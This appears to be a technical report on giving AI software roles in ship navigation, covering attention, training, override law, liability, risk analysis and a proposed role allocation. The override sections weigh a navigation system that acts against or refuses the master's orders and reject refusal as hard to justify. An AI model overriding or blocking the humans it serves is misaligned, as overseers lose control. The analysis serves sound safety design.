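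The provision on attention is the hardest to meet, because people are bad at monitoring, and telling them to stay attentive does not change that. Officers are more likely to stay attentive if they have navigation to do, such as choosing the manoeuvres while an AI observer looks for what they have missed. If the owner wants them to rest or do other work, the ship has to remain safe while nobody is paying attention.

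"Ample time" is easier to test than attention. The owner could hold unannounced drills at night and late in the watch, and time each takeover from the alert until the ship is safely on her new course. By the same calculation as for clean encounters, about 60 drills without a late takeover would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one in 20 takeovers are late. One ship with a weekly drill would need more than a year to complete them, but 20 similar ships could do so in three weeks. The drills should include silent failures as well as alerts, because an officer who responds quickly to an alarm may still miss a fault that doesn't trigger one.

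### How junior officers would learn

Using AI may weaken senior officers' skills and prevent junior officers from acquiring them. One respondent in Antwerp feared that junior officers would "no longer learn to judge traffic situations". Some navigators at Chalmers also worried that novices would rely on AI instead of learning. Most of the Chalmers navigators thought that knowledge of COLREG might become even more important, and one did not want courses on AI to replace basic seamanship in a three-year education.

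These are predictions by experienced people, who may overvalue the way they learned themselves. But the loss could plausibly happen through lack of practice. An officer with five encounters a day and 200 days at sea makes about 1,000 collision-avoidance decisions a year. If a decision-maker handles 95 per cent of them, the officer makes only the 50 that the software could not handle. A beginner would then face the hardest encounters without having practised on the easy ones. With an advisor, the officer still faces all 1,000 encounters but sees a proposed answer to each.

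Supporters can reply that AI systems create better training material than junior officers have had before. They can record every encounter, and a cadet could study hundreds of crossings in a few weeks, including near misses that no instructor would stage at sea. Instructors could pause a recording and ask what the cadet would do next. Jirak and colleagues list support for learning among the opportunities respondents saw, but list weaker independent judgement as the corresponding risk.

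The reply is convincing about recognising encounters. A recording is less useful for teaching cadets to act, because it cannot show how the other ship would have responded to the cadet's manoeuvre. A simulator can show this if it starts from the recorded situation and lets people steer both ships. Instructors also have to avoid treating the software's manoeuvre as the right answer, or cadets will learn whatever weights its designer chose. Recordings also don't teach officers to stay alert at four in the morning or to call the master in time.

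An advisor could preserve some of the practice by showing its proposal only after the officer has entered one. Jirak and colleagues asked respondents for their own assessment before showing them the assistant's, so the procedure is workable, at least in a survey. It takes time, but a minute's delay in the crossing loses only about 0.12 mile. The system could switch to immediate advice when the ships are close.

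A shipowner could test the effect of constant advice by giving it to one group of new officers for a year and asking another group to make their own plans before seeing any advice. Both groups would then navigate in a simulator, once without advice and once with a wrong proposal among several good ones. If the first group did worse only in the second exercise, the constant advice would have weakened their habit of checking but not their ability to navigate.

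## Who should prevail when officer and system disagree

Even a skilled officer will sometimes disagree with the software. In the crossing, the software may be about to turn to 030° when the officer sees an unlit fishing boat in that direction and wants to slow down instead. Or the officer may have misread the radar and ordered the ship to keep heading north, while the software has correctly calculated that the ship must turn.

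In a human override, a person takes control from the system, while in a machine override, the system acts against a human's order or in place of one. Machine override has several levels.

| Grade | What the system does | In the crossing | Can the officer still prevail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insists | Asks the officer to confirm an order that looks dangerous | Sounds an alarm until the officer confirms the northerly course | Yes, by confirming |
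| Acts when nobody answers | Manoeuvres once its alerts have gone unanswered | Slows down after two minutes of silence | Yes, by answering |
| Acts unless cancelled | Manoeuvres after a countdown, although the officer has ordered something else | Turns to 030° after sixty seconds | Yes, by cancelling in time |
| Refuses an order | Blocks the command | Keeps the rudder still when the officer orders a turn to port | No |

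If the system only asks the officer to confirm a disputed order, that barely counts as an override, because the ship still carries out the order. But confirming causes a delay, and in ten seconds a ship at 15 knots travels almost 80 metres.

### The master's authority in law

International law strongly favours the human. Under regulation 34-1 of SOLAS chapter V, reproduced in the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 610 MF Amendment 1 Navigation SOLAS Chapter V*, no owner, charterer, operating company or other person may prevent or restrict the master from "taking or executing any decision" that the master, as a professional, judges necessary to keep people safe at sea or to protect the marine environment.

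An owner who fits a system that blocks the master's helm orders has arguably prevented the master from executing a decision. A maker might object that software is not a person, but people install it and choose its settings. Showing that the software was right would not help the owner much, because the regulation depends on the master's judgement, not the outcome.

The weaker grades are easier to defend. If nobody on the bridge has made a decision, the system can act without restricting one. The regulation also names only the master, who could set the system to refuse certain orders from a junior officer, such as a turn to port in a crossing. However, the officer of the watch must be free to use the helm at once in an emergency and so would need a way to lift the block, which turns the refusal into insistence.

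The master also has authority under the International Safety Management Code, which requires shipping companies to run a documented safety management system. The company should establish in that system that the master has overriding authority over decisions on safety and pollution prevention, according to *Using the Master's Overriding Authority*, a guide from the International Group of P&I Clubs, an association of shipowners' liability insurers. According to the inspection website shipinspection.eu, this provision is paragraph 5.2, and the authority applies in normal circumstances as well as emergencies. On that reading, an owner cannot let software prevail in routine encounters and reserve the master's authority for emergencies.

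The IMO's MASS Code applies the same principle to ships. A human master is responsible for safe operation at all times, whatever the mode, and should have the means to intervene. Several masters may take turns on one voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment.

The means of overriding a navigation system should be simple to operate, independent of the system and immediate in effect (paragraph 16.5). Independence matters because a button that only sends a request to the navigation computer won't work if that computer has frozen. Elsewhere in the Code, IMO wants operators to be able to take control within a time that minimises risk and disruption (10.7.3). A designer might cite that passage to justify letting the system finish a turn before it releases the helm, but 16.5 deals specifically with navigation and should prevail.

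IMO defines override only as taking over functions that are "under autonomous or remote operation" (4.28). The definition covers an officer who takes control from software and a crew who take it from an operator ashore, but not software that takes control from an officer. This omission does not forbid every machine override, since a ship that slows down when nobody answers may be entering a fallback state. But a system that refuses the master's order is very hard to reconcile with a right to override it immediately.

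In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), based on a draft of the Code, the law scholar Shani Friedman doubts whether any function can be completely autonomous if people must be able to oversee and control it. Autonomy and human control are more compatible than she suggests, because software can choose a turn without help while a person keeps the power to stop it. IMO could still make the limits clearer by defining machine override. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026), the experience-building phase is meant to show where the Code needs amendments and additions.

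### A veto over turns

Under the MASS Code, the master approves the voyage plan but not each turn to avoid a collision. The master can still veto a turn, but this helps only if there is enough time to do so.

A veto can also make matters worse. Suppose the software turns a northbound ship to 030° to avoid another ship, and an officer who has not noticed the other ship cancels the manoeuvre after five minutes. Returning to north would lose most of the clearance, whereas handing over the helm with the ship still on 030° would preserve it. A human override should therefore transfer control without changing the heading, so that the officer has to order the return to north separately.

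The master can give some consent in advance by approving how far the ship may stray from her track. But a tight limit may interfere with a good manoeuvre. On 030° at 15 knots, the ship moves a mile off her track in eight minutes, about six minutes before she is closest to the other ship. If the limit is one mile, the software must then either exceed it or give up a safe passing distance.

IMO does not state what the ship should do if the master disagrees with a departure from the plan or fails to answer the alert about it, so the designer has to decide this beforehand. If the ship has left its planned route to avoid another ship, turning back towards that ship just to stay within the plan's limit would make no sense. The ship should therefore be allowed to cross the limit unless the limit marks a danger such as a shoal.

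### Who is liable

The MASS Code makes the master responsible for safe operation but contains no rule on who pays for damage. Existing collision law fills part of this gap. Under the 1910 Collision Convention, which many maritime countries apply, the ship at fault is liable, and if both ships are at fault, they share the loss in proportion to their fault. In practice the owner and its insurers usually pay, because an owner is generally liable for the crew's negligence.

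Software makes fault harder to locate. The table gives the arguments that a claimant might plausibly make after a collision.

| What happened | Argument against the owner | Who else might be blamed |
|---|---|---|
| The officer overrode a correct system | The owner answers for the officer's mistake | The officer, who dismissed a recorded warning |
| The officer followed a wrong system | The crew should have checked the advice | The maker, for a faulty product |
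| The system refused a correct order | The owner restricted the master's discretion | The maker, for designing the block |
| The system acted wrongly after nobody answered | The owner chose an unsafe fallback | The officer, for leaving the watch unattended |

In the third case, the master would be responsible for the ship's safety but unable to carry out the order that would have saved it. A legislature could remove this unfairness by transferring responsibility to the company or the maker. IMO has gone only part of the way by seeking software that is auditable and traceable to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it. This helps a claimant find those organisations but does not determine how much each party pays.

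Courts will depend heavily on the ship's records. IMO wants systems to log enough to reconstruct automated decisions and to keep the data for at least 30 days, while the Maritime and Coastguard Agency expects ordinary navigational records to be kept for at least 12 months. The software's log could therefore be deleted before a dispute is settled. The log may also be biased towards the system, because it shows every warning the officer dismissed but not what the software failed to detect, such as a fishing boat. Owners should therefore keep the raw camera and radar recordings of any disagreement.

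Friedman points to another gap in international law. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats marine pollution as something humans cause, so she asks whether a spill caused by an autonomous ship would count. It probably would, because the definition includes pollution people cause indirectly, and people send the ship to sea.

### When machine override beats advice

A simple model shows when it would help to let the system prevail. Suppose officer and system want different manoeuvres and exactly one of them is right. The system is right with probability q. If it only advises, the officer follows right advice with probability a and wrong advice with probability b. The probability of a wrong manoeuvre is then

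q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

The first term covers officers who reject right advice, and the second covers officers who accept wrong advice. If the system always prevails, the ship makes the wrong manoeuvre whenever the system is wrong, with probability 1 − q. When both errors cost the same, machine override does better if

q/(1 − q) > (1 − b)/(1 − a)

If an officer follows 80 per cent of right advice and 30 per cent of wrong advice, machine override causes fewer wrong manoeuvres than advice only when the system is right in more than about 78 per cent of disagreements. If the system is right in 70 of 100 disagreements, advice leads to 23 wrong manoeuvres and machine override to 30. If it is right in 85, advice leads to about 21 or 22 and machine override to 15.

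The officer's refusal is evidence that the system may be wrong. Letting the system override the officer helps only if its proposal is still more likely to be right than wrong after the refusal. At the threshold, q = 0.78, a proposal that this officer has rejected is about as likely to be right as wrong.

An officer who does not respond at all follows neither right nor wrong advice, so a and b are both zero and the threshold falls to 0.5. The system's action then only has to be better than letting the ship carry on as it is.

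A maker's overall accuracy figure is a poor guide to q, because officer and system agree in most encounters. Suppose the system is wrong in 10 encounters out of 1,000 and the officer in 20, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree about 30 times, and the system is right in about 20 of those, so q is about 0.67. That is still below 0.78, even though the system errs half as often as the officer. For q to reach 0.78, the officer would have to err about three and a half times as often as the system.

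The two errors may also have different costs. In a narrow channel, an unexpected turn could be worse than a late one. In open water with a ship closing, doing nothing is usually worse. If a wrong manoeuvre by the system costs k times as much as failing to make the right one, the condition becomes

q/(1 − q) > k(1 − b)/(1 − a)

| Officer | Costs equal (k = 1) | Wrong manoeuvre three times as costly (k = 3) | Failure to act three times as costly (k = ⅓) |
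|---|---|---|---|
| Very good judge of advice (a = 0.95, b = 0.1) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| The officer above (a = 0.8, b = 0.3) | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Poor judge of advice (a = 0.72, b = 0.68) | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| No response (a = b = 0) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The poor judge follows advice at the same rates as the students in Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment. Those rates cover all the advice the students received, including advice they would have agreed with anyway, so the rates only illustrate the effect.

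An owner could estimate q, the share of disagreements in which the system is right, by having masters judge the manoeuvres from those encounters without knowing whether the officer or the system proposed each one. The system would need to be right in about 87 of 100 disagreements to show with 95 per cent confidence that q exceeds 0.78. The result would apply only to similar waters and officers.

The model leaves out cases where both manoeuvres are safe or both are dangerous. It also treats a and b as fixed, but officers who know the software will step in may check less carefully. That would make the override look more valuable while making the ship less safe.

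### The engine that stops itself

Ships already have a form of machine override in the engine room. SOLAS requires main engines to shut off automatically if a failure, such as a loss of lubricating oil, could quickly lead to complete breakdown, serious damage or explosion. The flag government may allow the crew to override the shut-off. The rule is regulation II-1/27 in the Dutch government's consolidated edition, *Internationaal Verdrag voor de beveiliging van mensenlevens op zee, 1974* (Overheid.nl, 1974).

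Automatically stopping an engine to protect it from damage can endanger the ship. Bureau Veritas, a classification society, lists collision, grounding and contact with fixed objects as the main serious consequences of lost propulsion. On ships built since July 2004, Regulation II-1/31 therefore requires the automation to warn the officer of the watch of an impending slowdown or shutdown early enough for the officer to assess the navigational situation. The automation may then slow or stop the engine, but it must give the officer an opportunity to intervene.

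The general rule is that people can manually override automatic controls, and that a fault in the automation must not prevent them from doing so. As a narrow exception, the officer need not be given the chance to override them if doing so would wreck the engine or propulsion equipment within a short time, as when an engine overspeeds. The main reason for refusing the officer in that case is that the engine would soon be destroyed if it kept running, so the order would gain almost nothing.

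US rules also favour the mildest action that works. The Code of Federal Regulations (*46 C.F.R. §§ 62.25-15*) prohibits shipbuilders from fitting an automatic trip, which stops the machinery, if stopping it would leave the ship without propulsion and limiting its operation would be a safe alternative. After a trip, someone must reset the equipment by hand. The eCFR, the official online edition, lists the failsafe state of the propulsion safety trip as "As is & alarm", meaning that if the protective device itself fails, the engine keeps running and an alarm alerts the crew.

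A navigation system could follow the same principles as engine protection by warning early, slowing the ship before taking more drastic action, and leaving the officer in control if its own sensors fail. The precedent does not support a general power to refuse helm orders. An instrument can measure engine speed directly, and everyone agrees that overspeed is bad for the engine. But whether a turn to port is dangerous depends on what another crew will do, which the officer may know more about than the software.

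### When nobody answers the alarm

If no one answers the bridge watch alarm, it alerts more and more people, but it does not control the rudder or engine. IMO's performance standards do not require it to do more, and few merchant ships stop or turn automatically when the alarm goes unanswered.

Many small motorboats and trains have simpler devices. A cord stops the boat's engine if the driver falls overboard, and the train brakes automatically if the driver stops responding. These devices only detect that the driver is missing or unresponsive, so they don't need to assess traffic. But signals normally keep other trains away from a stopped one, and a small boat soon loses speed. A large ship takes much longer to stop, and stopping can itself be dangerous.

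Connecting the existing watch alarm to the engine would also be too slow. In the earlier example, the alarm reached the master after twelve and a half minutes, when the ships were 1.7 miles apart. If own ship slowed from 15 knots to 8 at that moment, they would pass only 0.3 mile apart. If she instead turned 60° to starboard, they would pass 0.7 mile apart. A system that prompted the officer to acknowledge this ship when she was 6 miles away, and slowed own ship to 8 knots after two minutes without a response, would increase the passing distance to about 1.4 miles. All three passing distances assume that own ship responds instantly.

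The system should therefore intervene only when a danger is developing and the officer has not responded. This also reduces needless interventions, because an officer who misses a button press in an empty sea puts nobody at risk. Any deliberate use of the helm or engine controls should count as a response, since an officer who is busy avoiding a collision should not have to stop to press a button.

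The system also needs to tell people what it is doing, so it should call the master before it acts and keep the alarm sounding while the ship slows. It should give up the helm as soon as someone takes it. Slowing down suits this crossing, but no fallback state is right everywhere.

### The case for machine override

The case for machine override is strongest when nobody on the bridge is making decisions. The master of the *Solong* had probably not noticed the tanker, so a system that slowed or turned the ship after repeated unanswered alerts would not have overruled any human judgement. Such a system might sometimes choose a poor manoeuvre, but continuing towards the tanker was certain to end in a collision.

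Supporters can also argue that human override protects ships less than regulators assume. *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Frizell and Weir, 2024), a paper on warships, argues that automation tends to fail suddenly and in complex situations, when an operator called in late is least able to help. An automated car that reaches its limits can pull over if the driver is not ready, but a warship that has just suffered battle damage cannot. Molloy similarly complains that regulations and design methods in civilian shipping treat human oversight as a layer of protection but do too little to make it possible.

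This is good evidence against relying on a last-minute human override, but it does not show that software should make the final decision. Frizell and Weir would rather avoid arrangements in which the machine controls the ship and a person waits to intervene if something goes wrong. They also value people's ability to improvise, which matters most when automation fails.

Officers can also override a correct system, as a flight crew did in July 2002 when two aircraft were converging over Überlingen in Germany. The aircraft's collision-avoidance systems told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew obeyed an air traffic controller who had told them to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. International aviation rules now make clear that pilots should follow the system's instruction over the controller's.

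The precedent supports giving good software more weight, with two qualifications. The pilots still fly the manoeuvre, so the software does not override them. The two aircraft's systems also coordinate, so one climbs while the other descends. Ships have no such standard system, and one ship's software can choose a turn that is correct by itself but conflicts with what the other ship's officer is about to do.

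A more cautious design would let the officer prevail until the officer's plan can no longer work. Ships respond slowly, so that point comes early. In the crossing, a 60° turn to starboard six minutes before the closest approach would give a clearance of 0.9 mile. The same turn three minutes before would give less than 0.4 mile, even if the ship turned instantly. If the system waits until it is certain the plan has failed, it may have no good manoeuvre left, but if it acts earlier, it will sometimes overrule an officer whose plan was sound.

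### The case against machine override

The system is least reliable in some of the disagreements that matter most. If the cameras and radar miss a fishing boat, the system may propose a turn towards it, and an officer who sees the boat through the window will object. Suppose the system is right in 85 per cent of ordinary disagreements but in only 5 per cent of those caused by a sensor fault. If sensor faults cause one disagreement in ten, q, the share of all disagreements in which the system is right, falls from 0.85 to 0.77, just below the threshold for the officer in the example. Letting a system with a good average record overrule the officer could therefore make the ship less safe.

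Adding a second computer to check the first does not help if both use the same radar. The software on Boeing's 737 MAX depended on one sensor. In two accidents that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, that sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots could interrupt the software, but it kept starting again. On a ship, the software should stay off after a human override until a person hands control back. Under IMO's provision for emergencies, the master and other designated people should likewise be able to keep control until the emergency is over.

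False position signals raise a similar problem, and someone can send them deliberately. An attacker might broadcast imitation satellite signals that make own ship's receiver report a position two miles too far west. If the other ship's receiver still works, software that compares the false position with the other ship's AIS report will calculate a CPA of about 1.7 miles instead of 0.2 and treat a turn as unnecessary. A system with the power to refuse orders might then block a correct turn to 030° because, from the false position, a shoal also appears to be in the way.

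Radar measures the other ship's distance and direction without using satellites, so it would still show a CPA of 0.2 mile. Near land, the software can also compare radar echoes of the coast with the chart. A designer should remove the system's power to override the officer whenever such independent measurements disagree. This would stop the software from enforcing a conclusion that its own instruments contradict, though it would not catch every attack.

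Supporters of machine override can reply that the officer may be relying on the same false position as the system. But neither the officer's right to overrule the autopilot nor a machine override would have saved the *Royal Majesty*, because nobody on the bridge thought the autopilot was wrong.

Letting the system refuse an order is much harder to justify than letting it act when nobody answers. Someone who reaches the bridge after the system has acted can still correct its mistake, whereas an officer whose order is refused can see the mistake but cannot correct it. An owner who worries about rash orders can get most of the benefit of refusal by having the system object, give a plain reason such as "ship to port, 0.8 mile", and require a single action to confirm the order. In the last minutes before a collision, a hard movement of the helm should take effect without confirmation.

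## Choosing a role for each task and stage of a voyage

An owner who lets software slow the ship when nobody responds has made the software a decision-maker, but only for that task in that situation. In port, the same owner may want it only to give warnings. Before the ship sails, somebody has to write down which role the software has for each task and situation, test the arrangement and, if the ship comes under the MASS Code, get the flag state to approve it.

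### How a flag government approves a role

The applicant, usually the owner or builder, works through five steps with the flag government. The steps may overlap.

| Step | What the applicant does | Example for collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design | Submits the concept of operations and a first risk assessment | Proposes that software choose turns in the open ocean and the officer choose them elsewhere |
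| Preliminary approval | Submits a full risk assessment, a task allocation summary, a list of departures from existing rules and a test plan | States who looks out, decides and steers, including after a radar failure |
| Testing | Runs simulations, then trials of the whole ship | Sails the ocean leg with an officer watching every turn |
| Final approval | Shows that the results meet the agreed criteria | Obtains a certificate that covers the ocean leg |
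| Operation | Repeats the affected part of the risk assessment after a change | Reassesses the software before using it on a busier route |

The task allocation summary sets out how people and machines divide the work in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. IMO wants the government to be able to use it to evaluate the operators' workload. This evaluation could reveal a plan in which the software returns collision avoidance to the officer just as a failed radar sets off several alarms. The record attached to the certificate also has a table for each phase of the voyage, showing who performs each function, who supervises it and where they are.

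A ship can start work under a provisional certificate before its full-scale trials. The applicant must first have tested the individual systems, and the government must have accepted any simulation results. Simulation may support the full-scale trials but should not replace them. The certificate limits the trials to a stated period and area. IMO also expects extra protection during trials, such as a different mode of operation from the final one, so an AI intended to make decisions might begin as an advisor.

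Approval covers the arrangement the government examined. A software update that may affect compatibility, security or stability can require another survey, as can a change to the concept of operations. IMO gives the example of a shore centre whose operators have approval to control one ship and then take on a second. If a ship moves to another country's flag, its certificate lapses, and the new government must be satisfied that the ship complies before issuing another.

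The weak point is the standard of comparison, the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". IMO puts no number on it, and nobody has measured how often officers fail per encounter, so each applicant has to agree criteria with a government. EMSA, the European Union's maritime safety agency, warns that flag states may interpret such approvals differently and so create different levels of safety.

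An owner who adds an observer or advisor to a full human watch normally does not need this approval. A task allocation summary would still be useful, because writing one requires the owner to decide who does what when the system fails.

### One hazard through STPA

IMO refers applicants to several methods for the risk assessment, including STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) and EMSA's Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT). The standard guide to STPA is Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018). *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024) lists the method's four steps: defining the purpose, modelling who controls what, identifying unsafe control actions, and working out how they could lead to a loss.

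Suppose the owner wants software to choose and make the turn to 030° in the crossing, and a fishing boat lies to starboard. The loss to prevent is the death of the boat's crew, and the hazard is that own ship passes too close to another vessel. In the control model, the officer supervises the software, the software orders headings, and the steering gear moves the rudder. The software gets its information from radar, cameras and AIS, and the officer gets it from the display and the view from the window.

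The analyst then asks how the order to turn could be unsafe. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, distinguishes four ways.

| Problem with the order | In the crossing |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The ship stays on north and passes 0.2 mile from the other ship |
| Given when unsafe | The ship turns towards the fishing boat |
| Given too early or too late | The ship turns after twelve minutes and clears the other ship by only 0.3 mile |
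| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The ship returns to north after five minutes and clears the other ship by less than 0.4 mile |

To explain the turn towards the boat, the analyst looks for errors in the software's picture of its surroundings. Thomas calls this picture the "process model" and notes that accidents often occur when it is wrong. Here are three ways it could be wrong, with a remedy for each:

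- Radar misses the boat, and glare hides it from the cameras. The software should turn by itself only into a sector that its working sensors have covered.
- The software attaches the boat's image to a container ship behind it. It should keep two separate objects on its list until it has good evidence that they are one.
- The boat disappears behind a wave and the software deletes it. It should keep a lost object on the list for several minutes.

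An officer who sees the boat may also wrongly assume that the software has detected it, and let the turn go ahead. An analyst who looked only for failed components could miss this error, because no component has failed. A display that lists the vessels the software has taken into account would help to correct the officer's assumption.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can directly affect which role the software is given. If the analysis shows that the cameras cannot cover the starboard side against a low sun, the software should propose turns to starboard but not carry them out. However, STPA does not show how often such glare occurs.

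### What RBAT adds

EMSA hired DNV to develop the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) between 2020 and 2024. EMSA says the tool is meant to assess whether new automation is at least as safe as conventional shipping. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into five parts: describing the automation, analysing hazards, analysing ways to prevent an accident, evaluating the risk, and controlling it.

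RBAT allows only one "performing agent", human or software, for each control action. If two seem to share an action, the analyst divides the action further or, if that becomes too detailed, names the agent that decides. This rule is useful for assigning roles because an entry such as "officer and software avoid collisions" has to become "software proposes the turn, officer orders it, software steers".

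The analyst also considers how often the ship meets conditions in which a failure could cause an accident. Exposure is low if those conditions exist for less than 1 per cent of the operating time in a phase of the voyage, medium from 1 to 10 per cent, and high above 10 per cent. If small boats are nearby for 0.5 per cent of the ocean leg and 15 per cent of the coastal leg, exposure for the same blind spot is low on the ocean leg and high on the coastal leg. They combine exposure with the severity of the worst credible outcome and the effectiveness of the safeguards.

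RBAT does not normally estimate how often the software will fail, because design faults make that too difficult. This is reasonable, but it means an owner cannot use a completed RBAT assessment in place of trials.

### Five tests for assigning a role

The owner still has to use these findings to choose a role for the system. Five factors can help: how well the system has performed in these conditions, how much time is available, whether the officer can check the output, how serious each kind of error would be, and whether there is a safe fallback.

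Evidence of a system's performance has to come from conditions like those of the task. Detection rates measured near the coast on a clear day don't show how well the system will detect objects in the open ocean at night. A short record is also weak evidence, even if it contains no failures. IMO's experience-building phase should produce more data, but DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) notes that IMO can adopt the binding code before that phase is complete.

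**Time** depends on how far away the system detects a danger and how long the officer needs to respond. For a boat that is not moving,

detection distance needed = own speed × time the officer needs + safety margin

The next table uses the earlier assumptions of 6 minutes for an officer doing paperwork on the bridge and 11 minutes for one asleep in a cabin, with a margin of half a mile.

| Own speed | Officer on the bridge | Officer asleep in a cabin |
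|---|---|---|
| 15 knots | 2.0 miles | 3.3 miles |
| 8 knots | 1.3 miles | 2.0 miles |

If the system reliably detects small boats at 2 miles, the ship can run at 15 knots with the officer on the bridge, but must slow to 8 knots if the officer is asleep in the cabin. Kvinnesland and colleagues call it active supervision when the officer watches continuously from the bridge, and passive supervision when the officer waits in the cabin for an alert. They suggest that active supervision can help when time is short, but it does so only while the officer is actually watching.

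An officer can check an AI system's proposal when they have information that does not come from the system. In clear weather, the officer can check a proposed turn to starboard by looking at the water there. In fog, the officer can compare the turn with the radar but cannot confirm by eye that the water is empty.

**The harm an error can do** depends on where the ship is. A needless 30° turn may lose five minutes in an empty ocean but could put the ship aground in a narrow channel. The more damage a wrong manoeuvre could do, the more often the system must be right before it may override the officer.

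**A safe fallback** limits the harm when the software cannot handle a situation. In open water the ship can usually slow down, but close to a berth in a strong crosswind, slowing may leave her with too little steering.

A system should act as decision-maker only if it passes on each of performance, cost and fallback. An owner should not average the results, because an excellent record does not help a ship if the system fails where she has no safe fallback. An advisor can have a weaker record, provided the officer has the time and information to check its proposals. If the officer cannot check them, the system should normally only observe. The exception is when the officer is unresponsive and the ship would otherwise carry on towards danger.

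### A proposed allocation for one cargo ship

The table below applies to a container ship with a full crew, a normal speed of 15 knots, and radar, AIS, colour cameras and thermal cameras. The ship's software can act as observer, advisor or decision-maker. The table is a proposal based on the evidence available in late 2026. No regulator has adopted it, and no trial has tested it as a whole.

For planning, an advisor proposes a route instead of a manoeuvre. The steering column shows who or what moves the rudder.

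| Situation | Looking out | Planning | Collision avoidance | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ocean by day | Observer | Advisor | Advisor | Autopilot |
| Open ocean at night, one officer | Observer | Advisor | Advisor | Autopilot |
| Dense crossing traffic | Observer | Advisor, before arrival | Advisor early, observer at close range | Helmsperson |
| Fog | Observer, without the colour cameras | Advisor | Advisor, at reduced speed | Autopilot, with a helmsperson ready |
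| Pilotage and berthing | Observer | Advisor, before the pilot boards | Observer | Helmsperson |
| Failed sensors | Observer, using what still works | None until the officer has checked the position | Observer | Helmsperson if the heading is in doubt |
| Unresponsive officer | Observer, alerting the master | None, so the approved plan stands | Decision-maker until someone takes over | Software |

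The system supplements the human lookout throughout the voyage, since it may notice what a tired person misses. The human lookout stays because of Rule 5 and the watchkeeping standards, so "one officer" at night means one officer and a separate lookout. A larger role for the system could be justified if those rules changed and trials covered hearing as well as sight, while frequent false alarms would justify a smaller one.

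The advisor role suits planning because the master usually has time to check a route and must approve it anyway under the MASS Code. If it proved reliable, software could be allowed to make small changes within limits set by the master. Out-of-date charts or an uncertain position would reduce its role.

Steering needs little judgement once someone has chosen the heading, so the autopilot can do it in open water. A helmsperson is better where the officer may need several quick changes of heading. Crews could use the autopilot more widely if it steered reliably in strong wind and current, but they would have to stop using it if the compass or steering gear developed a fault.

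Collision avoidance varies most.

| Situation | Reason for the role | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ocean by day | The officer has time to check, but the software has no long published record | Tens of thousands of ocean encounters with very few failures | Officers who accept wrong proposals in drills |
| Open ocean at night, one officer | There is still plenty of room, but small craft are harder to check by eye | The same record at night, including unlit boats | A failed thermal camera |
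| Dense crossing traffic | Duties can conflict, and slowing may cause a new danger | Trials with three or more ships and people steering the others | Proposals that keep changing |
| Fog | Radar supports the calculation, but nobody can check it by eye | A long record in fog and a second, independent radar | Many small craft, or too little visibility for the ship's speed |
| Pilotage and berthing | Local knowledge matters and there is little room for a fallback | Repeated trials at the same berth in different winds | Tugs or mooring boats that the sensors cannot follow |
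| Failed sensors | The software may not know what it is missing | A repair, then a check against an independent sensor | Remaining sensors that disagree |
| Unresponsive officer | Carrying on may be worse than an imperfect manoeuvre | Trials that justify turning as well as slowing | Fast ships close astern, where slowing is dangerous |

### Where supporters of each role would disagree

Supporters of AI decision-makers would give AI a larger role in the open ocean, and some, like ABB's Tervo, would let the officer leave the bridge there. They can argue that an officer who keeps approving sound proposals will soon approve them without thinking, so working with an AI advisor would be as boring as monitoring and add little protection. Japan's four approved ships already go further than this table recommends, in waters busier than the open ocean.

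The argument is good, and the open ocean by day is the best place to test it. The owner could first run the software silently and compare its choices with the officers', then let it turn the ship under a provisional certificate while an officer watches. If the software passed, the officer would no longer need to order each turn, but could leave the bridge only if the ship had another way to meet the lookout requirement in Rule 5.

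Supporters of AI observers would give AI a smaller role in several entries. SINTEF recommends starting with an electronic lookout and accepting more advanced systems in steps, so that crews and regulators gain experience. In fog or heavy traffic, its researchers might prefer warnings alone until the software can show the officer the uncertainty in its output. The drawback is that the officer has to work out every manoeuvre without help, including late in a tiring watch.

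The least certain entry in the table is withdrawing advice at close range in dense traffic. The case for doing so is that the officer has no time to check the advice and the software may rank conflicting duties differently from the crews of other ships. Supporters of AI advisors would object most to this entry because the officer is under most pressure at that point. The simulator study by Veitch and colleagues supports their objection, since people who took over ships did worse without decision support. An owner could settle the question for a particular ship by testing officers in a simulator with and without late advice, including some that is wrong.

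### Announcing and confirming a change of role

Changing roles during a voyage creates a risk that the officer and the software will each leave a decision to the other. IMO's rules for remote operation address a similar problem by requiring that only one location control the ship at a time, that both locations show clearly which one has control, and that the ship stay under control during the transfer. The same principles can work between an officer and software on one bridge.

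Suppose the ship is on trial as a decision-maker in the open ocean and will reach a busy traffic area in 20 minutes, or 5 miles at 15 knots. The change could work as follows:

1. The system announces when the officer will have to decide, and why.
2. The display shows the vessels it is tracking, any manoeuvre in progress, the ships it is giving way to, and any faults.
3. The officer checks the traffic and confirms by selecting the ship of greatest concern. This takes a few seconds longer than pressing "accept", but shows more than that someone is awake.
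4. Authority passes at a single moment. A sign beside the helm changes from "software decides" to "officer decides", the software stops ordering turns, and the log records the time.
5. If nobody confirms, the software keeps control, calls the master and slows the ship before she reaches the traffic.

To give authority back to the software, the officer makes a request and the software checks that its sensors are working within their limits. It then accepts or gives a reason for refusing. The officer's silence should never count as consent to a routine increase in the software's authority. In an emergency, the officer can take the helm at once and read the briefing afterwards.

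Traffic can also change too quickly for a 20-minute warning. If the limit were six ships within six miles, the role could switch back and forth as the sixth ship came and went. The owner can prevent this by requiring the software to offer to resume only after there have been fewer than four ships within that distance for ten minutes. The software should also finish any turn in progress before a planned handover, as an officer does before being relieved.

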